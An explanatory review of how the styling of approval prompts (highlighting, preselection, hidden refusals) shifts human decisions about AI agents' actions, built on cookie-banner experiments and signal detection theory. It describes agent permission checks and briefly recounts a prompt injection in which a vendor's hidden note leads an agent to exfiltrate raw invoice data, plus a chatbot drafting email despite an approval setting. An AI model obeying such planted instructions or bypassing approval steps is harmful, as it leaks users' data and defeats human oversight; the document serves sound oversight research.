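# How the design of approval prompts affects human decisions about AI agents' actions

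## What is an approval prompt, and how could its styling bias a decision?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to take actions such as reading and writing files, running commands, searching an inbox and sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask a person to allow or refuse an action before taking it. This request is called an approval prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in real use and found approval prompts in 15, including coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

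An approval prompt protects people only if their answer depends on the action the agent proposes. Their answer may also depend on how the prompt is presented, such as which button is brighter, which answer the cursor already rests on, or how many keystrokes a refusal takes. Critics of web design have long made this complaint about consent banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept or refuse cookies and similar tracking, but it may not apply to people supervising agents. To find out, we need to know what happens between an agent's proposal and a person's click, and what would count as evidence that the prompt's presentation affected the decision.

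### From proposal to execution

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code whether the tests still pass after a change. The model cannot run anything itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here Bash, the command line) and an input (`npm test`, which runs a project's tests). The software around the model holds the call and checks it in a fixed order that Anthropic documents for developers. Hooks, which are small scripts that can deny the call, run first. Deny rules then block any call they match, and ask rules send a matching call for confirmation even if another rule would allow it. Next, the permission mode, a session-wide setting, may approve whole classes of action, and allow rules approve the calls they name. If none of these settles the call, it goes to the approval step, where a person can answer. The software runs the command if the person approves it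 and drops it if they refuse.

Most routine tool calls don't trigger an approval prompt. Claude Code lists a directory or prints a file without asking, but it asks before running a `find` command that would delete what it finds.

Anthropic's documentation for the product shows the prompt for `npm test`, a short text menu titled "Bash command". The menu contains a plain description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a notice that the command requires approval. It ends with the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the person; and no.

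The prompt offers four answers, each with a different effect. A plain yes runs the command once. "Don't ask again" also saves a rule to disk, so matching commands run without a prompt anywhere in the same code repository, even in later sessions. A plain no normally ends the agent's turn. A no with a typed comment passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the agent continues working.

Another part of the prompt is the default, the answer that takes effect, or is already selected, if the person changes nothing. A screenshot may not show it. In a keyboard menu, the default is the line highlighted when the prompt opens, which Enter will accept. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for people who build such dialogs, warns against preselecting or focusing "approve" for risky operations, because a stray Enter or click could confirm something the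 user did not intend. Other keys can also cause unintended approvals. In older versions of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab inside the comment field of a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

### Styling, information and the asking rule

Styling means the features of a prompt that can change while the action and the available answers stay the same: colour, size, position, order, preselection and the effort each answer takes. A designer could put "No" at the top of the `npm test` menu, print "Yes" in green, or make the user type out "yes", all without changing the command or the four answers. Removing the "don't ask again" line would not count as styling, because it takes away an answer.

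Information is what a reviewer can learn about the action from the prompt. A prompt can show the literal command and still give little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reviewer may also need to know about earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer needs to know where the file came from, and changing the prompt's colours would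 not provide that information.

The asking rule determines which actions reach a person. Products differ considerably in their rules and do not always behave as their settings suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking when one permission was set to "Needs approval", and they reproduced this at least three times. ChatGPT's agent mode did not let them set permissions for the remote browser it operates.

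The asking rule also makes prompts harder to compare, because it changes the mix of actions that people see. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions shown to them when they reviewed actions as they came up, and 67% when permission policies had already settled some of the actions. The higher rate may not reflect less vigilance, because under the policies people saw only the actions routed to them. For this reason, the study draws no causal conclusion from the gap.

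A redesign can easily change information and styling together. For deleting a single resource that cannot be recovered, Cloudscape recommends a title that names the consequence, which is information, and a confirmation phrase that the user must type before the "Allow" button becomes active, which is effort and so styling. If people approved fewer deletions through such a dialog, the designer could not tell from the drop alone which part caused it. There has so far been little research on styling in approval prompts for agents. Wang and colleagues sort approval prompts along six dimensions, none of which is colour, order or preselection: what the person approves, how finely, what triggers the request, which answers are on offer, how the system limits fatigue, and what information it shows.

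### Why the approval rate is not enough

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company reads this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users review prompts carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were acceptable.

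Evaluating people's approvals requires sorting the requests into unsafe actions, which should be refused, and acceptable ones. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe actions that people approve, and the benign approval rate is the share of acceptable actions that they approve. Hossain and colleagues explain that the two rates belong together because an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate simply by getting reviewers to reject everything. Experimenters know which actions are unsafe because they wrote the scenarios, but a company monitoring its own users mostly does not know unless it inserts fake unsafe requests that cannot run.

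With both rates in hand, signal detection theory can separate how well people discriminate from how readily they say yes. Psychologists first applied it in studies of perception, where a listener has to report whether a faint tone was present. Imagine that each proposed action leaves the reviewer with some impression of how acceptable it is. Acceptable actions leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The reviewer approves whatever falls above a certain cut-off. Write H for the benign approval rate and F for the unsafe approval rate. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are then

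d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly −1.

The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity: the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At zero the reviewer cannot tell unsafe actions from acceptable ones, and the larger it gets, the better the reviewer tells them apart. The second, c, is the approval threshold, the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the peaks. Zero means no leaning either way, a negative value means a leaning towards approval, and a positive value a leaning towards refusal. (Some studies treat the unsafe action as the thing to detect and refusal as the "yes". Their d′ comes out the same and their c changes sign.)

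McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* illustrates the difference with two equally trained radiologists who look at the same scan. One dreads missing an early tumour and the other dreads needless surgery, so they give different answers in doubtful cases. They have different thresholds for reporting a tumour, which is what "bias" means here. Neither threshold is a mistake in itself, since the right one depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The objection to styling is that it might move the threshold for a reason unrelated to that harm or to the action.

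An example with invented numbers illustrates how the measures work. It compares a prompt with two variants, one with a brighter "Allow" button and one that explains more clearly what the command will do. In this example, 2% of all requests are unsafe.

| Invented prompt | Benign approval rate (H) | Unsafe approval rate (F) | d′ | c | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 89% |
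| Brighter "Allow" | 95% | 44% | 1.80 | −0.75 | 94% |
| Clearer account of the effect | 94% | 21% | 2.36 | −0.37 | 93% |

The two new versions, one with a brighter button and one with clearer text, raise the overall approval rate by about the same amount. But people approve nearly half of the unsafe actions with the brighter button, while with the clearer text they approve fewer unsafe actions than before and also refuse fewer acceptable ones. A company that tracked only the overall approval rate would miss this difference.

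Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and that yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether they are. If the widths differ, a shift in threshold can look like a change in sensitivity. d′ also has no finite value when a reviewer approves every unsafe action, because z of 100% is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of approvals and 1 to each total number of trials before computing the rates. The correction matters most when each person sees only a few unsafe requests, as is usually the case in studies of approval prompts.

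Researchers have already used the theory to model how people respond to phishing emails, as *Many phish in the 𝒞* describes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI systems.

### How styling could do it

A button's colour carries no evidence about the command above it, so changing the colour should mainly move the threshold for approving, while better information should raise sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that an interface can shift the threshold and leave sensitivity roughly unchanged. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. In all three versions that offered a recommendation, people needed less evidence to say yes than people without help did (the threshold,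 c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34), while sensitivity, d′, did not differ significantly between versions. The experiment used word puzzles with explicit advice and did not vary the styling of buttons, so it supports measuring threshold and sensitivity separately more than it supports any claim about colour.

The expectation could also be wrong. If a bright button draws attention away from the command, or gets people to answer before they have read it, sensitivity will fall too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces among the things that keep people from noticing the cues they need.

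The first common explanation for why styling might matter is attention. Prominence is how strongly one answer draws the eye compared with the others, and a person in a hurry may choose the answer they see first. Research on phishing offers some indirect support. *The Geometry of Suspicion* notes that salient design elements can influence where people look, and that people may check a cue without taking in the information it provides.

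Another explanation is that people tend to avoid effort. If refusing takes more steps than approving, for instance because "No" is on a second screen, some people who would mildly prefer to refuse will not bother. Making one answer take more steps than another is called obstruction. People can also save effort by reading less. Benk and Miller suggest that people adapt their strategy to the aid they have in order to save work. Their participants took 29 seconds per decision when given only a recommendation, and 49 seconds when they had to explore the evidence without one.

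People may also read the default as a recommendation. A user who does not know what a command does could reasonably assume that the designers preselected the answer that suits most people. Whether it is a mistake to read the default this way depends on why the designers chose it.

These accounts lead to different predictions, so experiments can test them. If attention is the cause, prominence should matter even when both answers take one click. If effort is the cause, colour should have little effect and an extra screen a large one. If people follow a default because they take it for advice, it should lose its influence on those who distrust the company or know the command well.

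Most of the relevant experiments studied consent banners. A banner has much the same parts as an approval prompt: a text, two or more answers, perhaps a preselected one, and sometimes a refusal that takes longer to reach. But experimenters can't mark a visitor's acceptance of cookies as right or wrong, because that depends on what the visitor wants. A banner study therefore usually yields a single acceptance rate, with no H and F to compare. The visitor's position also differs from a programmer's. For a visitor, the banner is an obstacle on the way to a page, and the website usually gains from a yes. A programmer has asked for the work that the prompt interrupts, may answer dozens of prompts in a day, and personally bears the damage if an approved command deletes the wrong files.

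## Does a more prominent "accept" button raise consent?

On many consent banners the "Accept" button is a solid, bright colour and the "Reject" button beside it is pale. Gundelach and Herrmann (2023), in *Cookiescanner*, note that a task force of European data protection authorities counts such highlighting among the designs that can make consent invalid. They also report that a German field experiment found that highlighting had an effect, but two later studies could not confirm this.

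The studies conflict less than that summary suggests, because they compared different things and at least one was too small to detect the effect.

### A field experiment on a German website

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments on a German-language e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. Each of the 82,890 visitors saw one version of a banner and did not yet know it was part of a study. The banner did not block the page, so visitors could ignore it. Nearly four in five visitors used a phone or tablet.

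In the first experiment, the researchers tested a banner with two equally styled buttons in different positions on the screen. When the banner was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked one of its answers or closed it, compared with 2.9% when it was a small bar at the top. The researchers suspect the corner box got more clicks because it covered text people wanted to read.

The second experiment tested highlighting with about 36,000 visitors and nine versions of the banner. Some visitors saw a notice whose only answer was "Accept". On mobile devices, 39.2% accepted when the word was a plain text link and 50.8% when it was a highlighted button. On desktop computers, the figures were 21.1% and 26.9%. Since these visitors had no option to refuse, the extra acceptances must have come from people who would otherwise have ignored the notice. The comparison does not isolate the effect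 of colour, because one version was a link and the other a button.

Other visitors saw both "Accept" and "Decline", with "Accept" either highlighted or styled the same as "Decline". Utz and colleagues report a large overall effect of nudging on choice (a Cramér's V of 0.50, where 0 means no association and 1 means complete association). But that figure combines highlighted buttons with pre-ticked boxes, and the pre-ticked boxes had a much larger effect than the highlighting.

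The banners with boxes listed either purposes, such as analytics and marketing, or individual services, such as YouTube. When every box started out ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When the boxes started out empty, fewer than 0.1% did, although 1% to 4% ticked at least one. The researchers compared this with about three million decisions recorded on 2,000 other sites by Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners. Among people on those sites who either accepted or declined everything, 98.84% accepted when all the boxes were ticked in advance and 5.59% when none were. The experiment's figures on the same measure were 83.55% and 0.16%. The Cookiebot comparison suggests that the result was not peculiar to one shop, although the two designs were not assigned to those sites at random.

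The third experiment varied the text. Saying that the site "uses cookies" rather than "collects your data" slightly affected how many people answered, and adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

### The Karlsruhe experiment

Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022), in *Cookie Disclaimers*, tested button colour and the link format separately. They recruited people through Clickworker, a German platform for small paid jobs, and told them the study was about website design. Participants first saw a banner, which they had to answer to continue. The analysis covers 521 people, nearly all on computers rather than phones. Each saw one of 40 banners, which combined five ways of styling the refusal option, four labels for it and two explanatory texts.

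To find out what counts as highlighting, the researchers first asked 71 other people which button on a banner stood out most. When "Accept" had a blue background and "Reject" a white one, 96% chose "Accept". When the colours were reversed, 92% chose "Reject" if it was on the right and 80% if it was on the left. In the main study, the researchers therefore used colour, and to a lesser extent position, to define a highlighted button, so even this experiment may not test colour alone.

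When the two buttons were identical, 57% of participants accepted all cookies. The share was about 64% (calculated from the published totals) when "Accept" was highlighted and 43% when the refusal was highlighted. Neither share differed significantly from the result with identical buttons, but the two differed significantly from each other, so the study did find some effect of highlighting.

Presenting the refusal as a text link in or after the explanation had a much larger effect, with about 90% accepting. Refusing still took one click, so extra effort cannot be the reason. Many people seem to have missed the link. Of the 14 participants who said they had noticed only one option, 13 had seen a version with a link. Of the 26 whose answers the researchers classed as accepting by accident, 19 had seen a version with a link.

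The reasons participants gave in their own words suggest who follows a highlight. When "Accept" was highlighted, all 26 people who mentioned saving time or effort accepted. When the refusal was highlighted, 11 such people accepted and 11 refused. People who mentioned privacy in general terms all refused, 16 with "Accept" highlighted, 15 with the refusal highlighted and 17 with identical buttons. These numbers are small, and people gave their reasons after the fact, but they fit the idea that people with a settled view keep to it, while people who just want the banner gone press whatever stands out. The link also affected people with a settled view. In each of the two link versions, only four people refused and gave privacy as the reason.

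The label on the refusal option also mattered. The odds of accepting were about 60% lower when it read "Only necessary cookies" than when it read "Reject". Berens and colleagues point to the 49 participants who feared that the website would not work properly without cookies. "Only necessary cookies" may reduce that fear, which "Reject" may reinforce. Unlike styling, this wording gives people information. A longer text recommending acceptance had no significant effect, and only 34% of participants said they had read the explanation.

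### A week of browsing in the United States

There appears to be no meta-analysis of highlighting on consent banners. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) is a systematic review that covers banner research but does not pool effect sizes. The most precise estimates come from a more recent experiment.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied 563 Americans who had installed a browser extension that showed its own consent banners. The extension picked one of six banner designs at random for every new website, first on 20 assigned sites and then during a week of each person's normal browsing. It passed people's answers on to the websites where it could, so their choices had real consequences.

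The baseline design listed "settings", "accept" and "reject" in that order and in the same style. With it, 65% accepted all cookies on the assigned sites and 61% did in normal browsing. Moving "accept" to the top and greying out the other two answers raised acceptance by 3.5 percentage points on the assigned sites and 3.1 points in normal browsing. Moving "accept" to the top alone raised acceptance by 2.0 points on the assigned sites, which was not a significant change, and by 3.8 points in normal browsing. Greying out the other answers therefore had no measurable additional effect in normal browsing. Judging by the published standard errors, the data rule out an additional effect greater than about two points in normal browsing and about four on the assigned sites. By comparison, hiding the refusal behind the settings button cut refusals on the assigned sites by 17.8 points.

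Button placement mostly affected people who would otherwise have closed the banner without answering. With "accept" at the top in normal browsing, closures fell by 4.1 points and refusals barely changed. With "reject" at the top, closures fell by 2.3 points, refusals rose by 2.0, and acceptance barely changed.

In an updated version of *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) describes the effect of greying out as "null-to-small". The update adds a survey in which Europeans' attitudes to privacy resembled those of the American participants. That is only indirect evidence that colour would matter as little in Europe as in the US.

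### Why the results seem to conflict

Odds ratios make the experiments easier to compare. The odds of acceptance are the share of people who accept divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio is the odds under one design divided by the odds under another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios for Berens and colleagues come from their paper, and the others are approximate, calculated from published percentages, sample sizes and standard errors.

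| Experiment | Change in design | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utz and colleagues, mobile | "Accept" from text link to highlighted button | 1.60 | 1.45–1.77 |
| Utz and colleagues, desktop | The same | 1.38 | 1.10–1.72 |
| Berens and colleagues | "Accept" highlighted instead of identical buttons | 1.37 | 0.61–3.10 |
| Berens and colleagues | "Accept" highlighted instead of the refusal | 2.43 | 1.10–5.35 |
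| Berens and colleagues | Refusal as a link after the text instead of a button | 6.77 | 2.37–19.3 |
| Farronato and colleagues, assigned sites | "Accept" at the top, other answers grey | 1.17 | 1.07–1.28 |
| Farronato and colleagues, normal browsing | The same | 1.14 | 1.04–1.26 |

The non-significant estimate from Karlsruhe is almost the same as the significant one that Utz and colleagues obtained on desktop computers, but it is less precise. Berens and colleagues had about 100 people per button style. With a baseline acceptance of 57%, their interval includes anything between a fall to 45% and a rise to 80%. They would have needed roughly 760 people per style for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 57% to 64%, and they say that the effect may have been too small for their sample to detect. Small groups are common in this field. For example, *Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues,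 2022) spread 1,109 participants over 12 banners, or about 92 per banner.

Researchers also disagree about what the German field experiment found. Berens and colleagues take it to show that highlighting works and contrast this with their own result, while Farronato and colleagues cite it as showing that visual salience has a minimal effect. The experiment's headline measure suggests the first reading because it includes the ticked boxes.

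Sample size may not be the only reason some studies found no effect. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, found no effect of a blue "Agree" button, but most of their participants agreed whatever the design, which left little room for an increase. An odds ratio of 1.4 raises acceptance by eight percentage points from a starting level of 57%, but by only four from 83% and about one from 95%. Farronato and colleagues report that 83% accepted without any nudge in the French experiment by Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*. A ceiling cannot explain the Karlsruhe result, because the link in that study raised acceptance from 57% to about 90%.

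Another possible explanation is habit. Berens and colleagues suggest that highlighting became less effective after the earlier field experiment because people who cared about privacy learned not to click the highlighted button. If so, people who have seen fewer banners should respond more strongly. Americans see fewer because no federal law requires them, but the effect in the American experiment was small. Farronato and colleagues also varied how often banners could appear, at most every 10 minutes or every 60, and found no difference in people's choices. The experiment's one week is too short to reproduce years of exposure, so this result counts against the habit explanation but doesn't rule it out.

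Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) object in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* that experiments use a narrow range of highlights, such as a single blue button. This is a good reason not to generalise to other colours or stronger contrasts, but it does not explain the conflict, because all three European experiments used blue.

Grossman and colleagues also suspect that people in a controlled experiment share data more freely because they trust the researchers to protect it. The visitors to the German shop did not know they were in a study, while the Karlsruhe participants had signed up for one. But in the American experiment, the effects were similar when the same people made assigned visits and when they browsed normally. A more important difference may be whether people can leave the question unanswered. On the German shop's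 site, a highlighted button could gain consent from visitors who would otherwise have ignored the notice. In Karlsruhe everyone had to answer, so the highlight could raise consent only by turning refusals into acceptances. An approval prompt is closer to the Karlsruhe setting, because the agent's action waits until the person answers.

### Measuring prominence

The researchers in these experiments decided what a prominent button looked like, and only Berens and colleagues checked their choice with a separate group of people. Grossman and colleagues tried to compute prominence from screenshots. In December 2024 they visited 2,579 websites from IP addresses in Paris and New York and ran the screenshots through DeepRare, a computer vision model. DeepRare scores each pixel from 0 to 255 by how rare its visual features are in the image, on the assumption that rare features draw the eye.

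The researchers drew a box around each button and combined the average and highest scores inside it. They repeated the calculation on slightly altered copies of the image, with shifted colours or a mirrored layout, to average out quirks of the model. Without the altered copies, the average scores on the Washington Post's banner were 161.6 for the accept button, 160.9 for the refuse button and 84.5 for the settings button.

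A gap as small as the one between the first two buttons could be noise. Grossman and colleagues therefore called a banner manipulative only if "accept" scored at least 7% higher than every other button. They based the threshold on perception research, in which the smallest noticeable differences range from 1.6% for contrast to 6.8% for angular size. Nobody has measured the equivalent for salience, so 7% is a cautious guess. By this standard, 38.0% of 894 banners that otherwise complied with EU rules favoured "accept". An older method based only on contrast flagged 27.0% of the same banners. The refusal button was the most salient on 7.6% of them.

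The scores, which range from 0 to 1, also show which features make a button salient, at least to the model. An increase of one standard deviation in contrast with the background raised a button's score by 0.105, while a similar increase in distance from the centre of the page lowered it by 0.084. Placing the button in the banner's upper corner lowered the score by 0.157, and styling the answer as a link lowered it by 0.074. Size made very little difference after accounting for the other features.

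Grossman and colleagues recorded neither eye movements nor choices, so their salience scores estimate how prominent an option is but don't measure how people respond to it. The Karlsruhe results suggest that these scores can fail to predict choices. There, turning the refusal into a link changed acceptance far more than colour did, although in the model a link lowers the score by less than a typical increase in contrast raises it. This may be partly because links usually have less contrast too. But people may also fail to recognise a few linked words in a paragraph as one of the answers, and a salience score would not capture that.

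### What colour does by itself

When both answers are buttons and each takes one click, colour seems to make people slightly more likely to choose the highlighted answer. In the American experiment, order and colour together had an effect of three to four percentage points, and colour may have contributed nothing. The Karlsruhe data are consistent with a larger effect when people must answer, particularly if a designer moves the highlight from the "reject" button to the "accept" button. None of these experiments varied the contrast in measured steps, so they cannot show whether a much brighter button would have a larger effect.

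The size of the effect probably depends on how many people have no firm view. Many visitors have none when they see a consent banner, because most care little about cookies. A brighter button should have little effect on a programmer who has read and understood a command, since they have a reason to approve or reject it. But a programmer who has stopped reading by the thirtieth prompt of the day is more like the visitor who wants the banner gone. The banner experiments cannot show how often people who supervise agents stop reading, or whether the extra approvals due to colour would be for unsafe actions.

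## What do preselected answers and hidden refusals do to consent?

A brighter button changes what people notice first, but both answers still take one click. Many websites go further by putting the refusal on a second screen or selecting an answer in advance. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) looked for both practices in 680 consent banners from five large suppliers, collected from the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. Of these banners, 50.1% had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let people refuse everything in as few clicks as it took to accept everything. More than half (56.2%) preselected optional purposes or advertising partners.

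### A small experiment with a missing button

Nouwens and colleagues then tested how removing the "reject all" button from the first screen affects consent. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on every fourth page they visited. The pop-up was either a strip that left the page usable or a box that blocked it. Its first screen had either both an "accept all" and a "reject all" button, or only "accept all", with the option to refuse on a later screen. Each person saw each of the four versions at least four times.

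Removing "reject all" from the first screen raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points for the box, which blocked the page, and by 23.1 for the strip, which did not. Blocking the page made no difference to the answers people gave, but they ignored the strip more than three times as often as the box.

Forty people is a small sample, but everyone saw every version, so differences in people's attitudes to privacy do not distort the comparison. Each estimate rests on 320 answers, and the 95% interval for the box runs from 14.9 to 29.0 points. (For the strip, the published upper limit is lower than the estimate, which must be a misprint.) The box's interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because it doesn't allow for some people reacting to the missing button more strongly than others. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

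Whether other people would react the same way is less certain. The participants were 26 on average, and 30 of the 40 had a degree. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and a university mailing list, told them the study was about web tracking, and emailed them an explanation of how the pop-ups worked. They excluded another eight people who finished the study but said that taking part had affected their answers. Nouwens and colleagues argue that young, educated people should cope with such pop-ups better than most, which would make the effect larger in the general population. The experiment can't test that, and it provides better evidence that hidden refusals affect consent than of the size of the effect.

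It is unclear why hiding the refusal on a second screen affects consent. Reaching it takes an extra click, but it is also easy to miss. In 93.1% of cases, participants never went beyond the first screen. Some said afterwards that the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the next screen. For them, the problem was not knowing they could refuse, rather than the effort of doing so.

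### Two experiments with the designs reversed

Graßl and colleagues compared preselection, colour and obstruction in the two experiments of *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*. They recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and told them they were rating the look of eight news websites. The sites were invented, and each opened with a consent banner. The banner had radio buttons for "Agree" and "Do Not Agree" and a "Continue" button to confirm the choice.

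The eight banners covered every combination of three features: whether one answer was preselected, whether that answer was blue, and whether the other answer was hidden behind a button labelled "Manage options". Everyone saw all eight banners in random order.

In the first experiment, with 228 people, all three features were designed to favour "Agree". People agreed in 93.8% of cases, and only 4.0% of participants ever changed their answer between sites. None of the features had a clear effect, but agreement was so high that there was little room for one. For preselection, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 6.7, which includes both a halving of the odds of agreeing and a sixfold increase.

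The second experiment, with 255 people, reversed the features to favour "Do Not Agree". Participants agreed in 53.2% of cases, and 36.1% of participants changed their answer at least once. Preselecting the refusal lowered the odds of agreeing (odds ratio 0.47), as did hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" (0.38). Making the refusal blue had no detectable effect (1.06).

If 70% of people agree when the banner is plain, the odds of agreeing are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Preselecting the refusal multiplies these odds by 0.47, so 1.10 people agree for every one who refuses, and the share who agree falls to 1.10 / 2.10, or 52%. Hiding "Agree" would lower it to 47%. If 94% agreed with the plain banner, the same ratio of 0.47 would lower the share only to 88%. These conversions are approximate because the statistical model behind the ratios gives each participant a separate starting point. Across a whole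 group, the change would usually be smaller.

The odds ratios account for only part of the fall from 93.8% to 53.2%. From a starting rate of 93.8%, agreement would drop to roughly 73% on a banner that preselected the refusal and also hid "Agree", and would average about 85% over all eight banners. Something else must have lowered agreement, probably on the plain banner too. Graßl and colleagues suspect that years of consent banners have trained people to click "Agree" automatically. Seeing a few banners that worked the other way round may have broken that habit for the rest of the session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

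Some people may not have noticed that they were refusing. After rating the websites, participants saw pictures of the banners and said which answer they had given. They were wrong about 2.6% of their decisions in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. Although the reversed designs changed many answers, participants reported thinking little about their answers in both experiments, with averages of 21 and 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

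Unexpectedly for the researchers, people in both experiments also felt slightly more in control of their data when obstruction hid one of the answers. The researchers suggest that the words "Manage options" may have given that impression.

### A field experiment with real consequences

The American experiment by Farronato and colleagues is the largest test of hidden refusals considered here, and the only one of these three in which the answers affected what websites did. The browser extension chose a design at random for each new site, so the analysis compares the same person's answers across designs. The analysis covers about 11,100 answers on the assigned sites and 12,600 in normal browsing. A pilot found no sign that seeing one design affected people's answers to the next.

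The banner replaced a site's own consent banner where there was one, and it also appeared on sites that had none. Every design had an X in the corner, so people could close the banner without choosing. The participants are not a random sample of Americans, since all had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing.

One design showed only "accept" and "settings". To refuse, people had to open the settings, where no boxes were ticked, and confirm. Opening the settings added only about four seconds, yet refusals fell from 24% to about 6% on the assigned sites and from 14% to about 5% in normal browsing, so this short delay put off at least two-thirds of the people who would otherwise have refused.

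Most of these people did not switch to accepting everything. The design also put "accept" at the top, and the researchers separated the effect of hiding the refusal from that of the new order. On the assigned sites, hiding the refusal raised full acceptance by 6.3 points, partial acceptance by 5.9 and closures by 4.9. In normal browsing, closures rose by 6.0 points, while full acceptance rose by only 1.7, which was not significant.

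This may explain much of the gap between these results and the 22 to 23 points in the smaller experiment, where people who ignored a pop-up saw it again later. In the larger experiment, participants could quickly dismiss the pop-up by clicking the X.

Another design hid "accept" and showed only "reject" and "settings". Acceptance fell by 46 points on the assigned sites and 43 in normal browsing. Most of the drop in normal browsing came from people closing the prompt without answering. Closures rose by 30 points, while refusals rose by only 9.

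Closing the banner was common even when it showed all the answers. With the baseline design, 8% of people closed it on the assigned sites and 22% closed it in normal browsing, where accepting all cookies was the only more common response. In a survey at the end of the study, 52% said that clicking the X would refuse all cookies and 22% said it would accept them. The rest were unsure or did not answer. American websites usually keep tracking visitors who close the banner, so most respondents were wrong about what clicking the X usually does.

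When the researchers also counted each closure as the person understood it, about 30% of people meant to refuse in both phases, although only 14% clicked "reject" on the baseline banner in normal browsing. On a site that treats closing as acceptance, about half of the people who meant to refuse would be tracked anyway. Hiding the refusal makes this worse because it leads more people to close the banner. Counting only clicks on "accept" will therefore underestimate how much tracking a hidden refusal produces.

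### What the banners cost people

Farronato and colleagues also estimated how much different consent policies are worth to users. Their statistical model infers from people's choices how much they value accepting, refusing or customising, and how much they dislike the extra click. To express this in dollars, they valued the four seconds spent on the settings at each person's hourly income, over the roughly 53 websites people visited in a week. The model sorts users into three groups: 45% who like accepting, 18% who strongly dislike being tracked, and 37% who are more willing to customise their settings.

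In the usual American design, the option to refuse is hidden and closing the banner counts as acceptance. Compared with that design, showing all the options clearly while still counting closing as acceptance would be worth about $0.60 more per person per week. Making sure people know what closing does would add about $0.20 more.

If closing the banner meant refusal, the average outcome would barely change, but people who dislike tracking would gain about $1.00 a week, while the other two groups would lose about $0.26 and $0.35. The paper calls a clear banner with acceptance as the default "optimal" because it has the highest average of the banners, even though it is worse for the people who most want to refuse.

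The largest gain would come from asking people less often. A single browser setting that applied to every website would be worth $3.70 a week more than the best banner, mainly because people would no longer spend about seven seconds on each banner.

The experiment did not vary what happened when people closed the banner, so the estimates for different rules come from the model alone. The model assumes that people's choices show what is good for them, apart from mistakes about what closing does and the influence of the styling. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, asks whether so many people accept because they fear that the site will work less well if they refuse. If so, acceptance is worth less to them than the model assumes. One passage describing the model swaps the two main beliefs about closing. This looks like a slip in the text, but if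 the calculation contained the same error, the estimates for the different rules would change.

This way of valuing choices would not work for approval prompts. Although people who accept cookies may want them, approving a command that deletes the wrong files does not show that a person wanted to lose those files.

### Three meanings of "default"

These studies use "default" to mean three things: a ticked box, a preselected answer, and the rule for what happens when nobody answers.

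When a form lists several settings with their boxes already ticked, keeping them takes no work, but changing them all may take many clicks. People tend to submit boxes as they find them. In the experiments by Nouwens and colleagues, every box started out empty, and 103 of the 124 answers given through the detailed controls left them all empty. People showed the same tendency in the German shop experiment, where the boxes started out ticked. The equivalent in an approval prompt would be a list of several permissions that the person is asked to confirm together.

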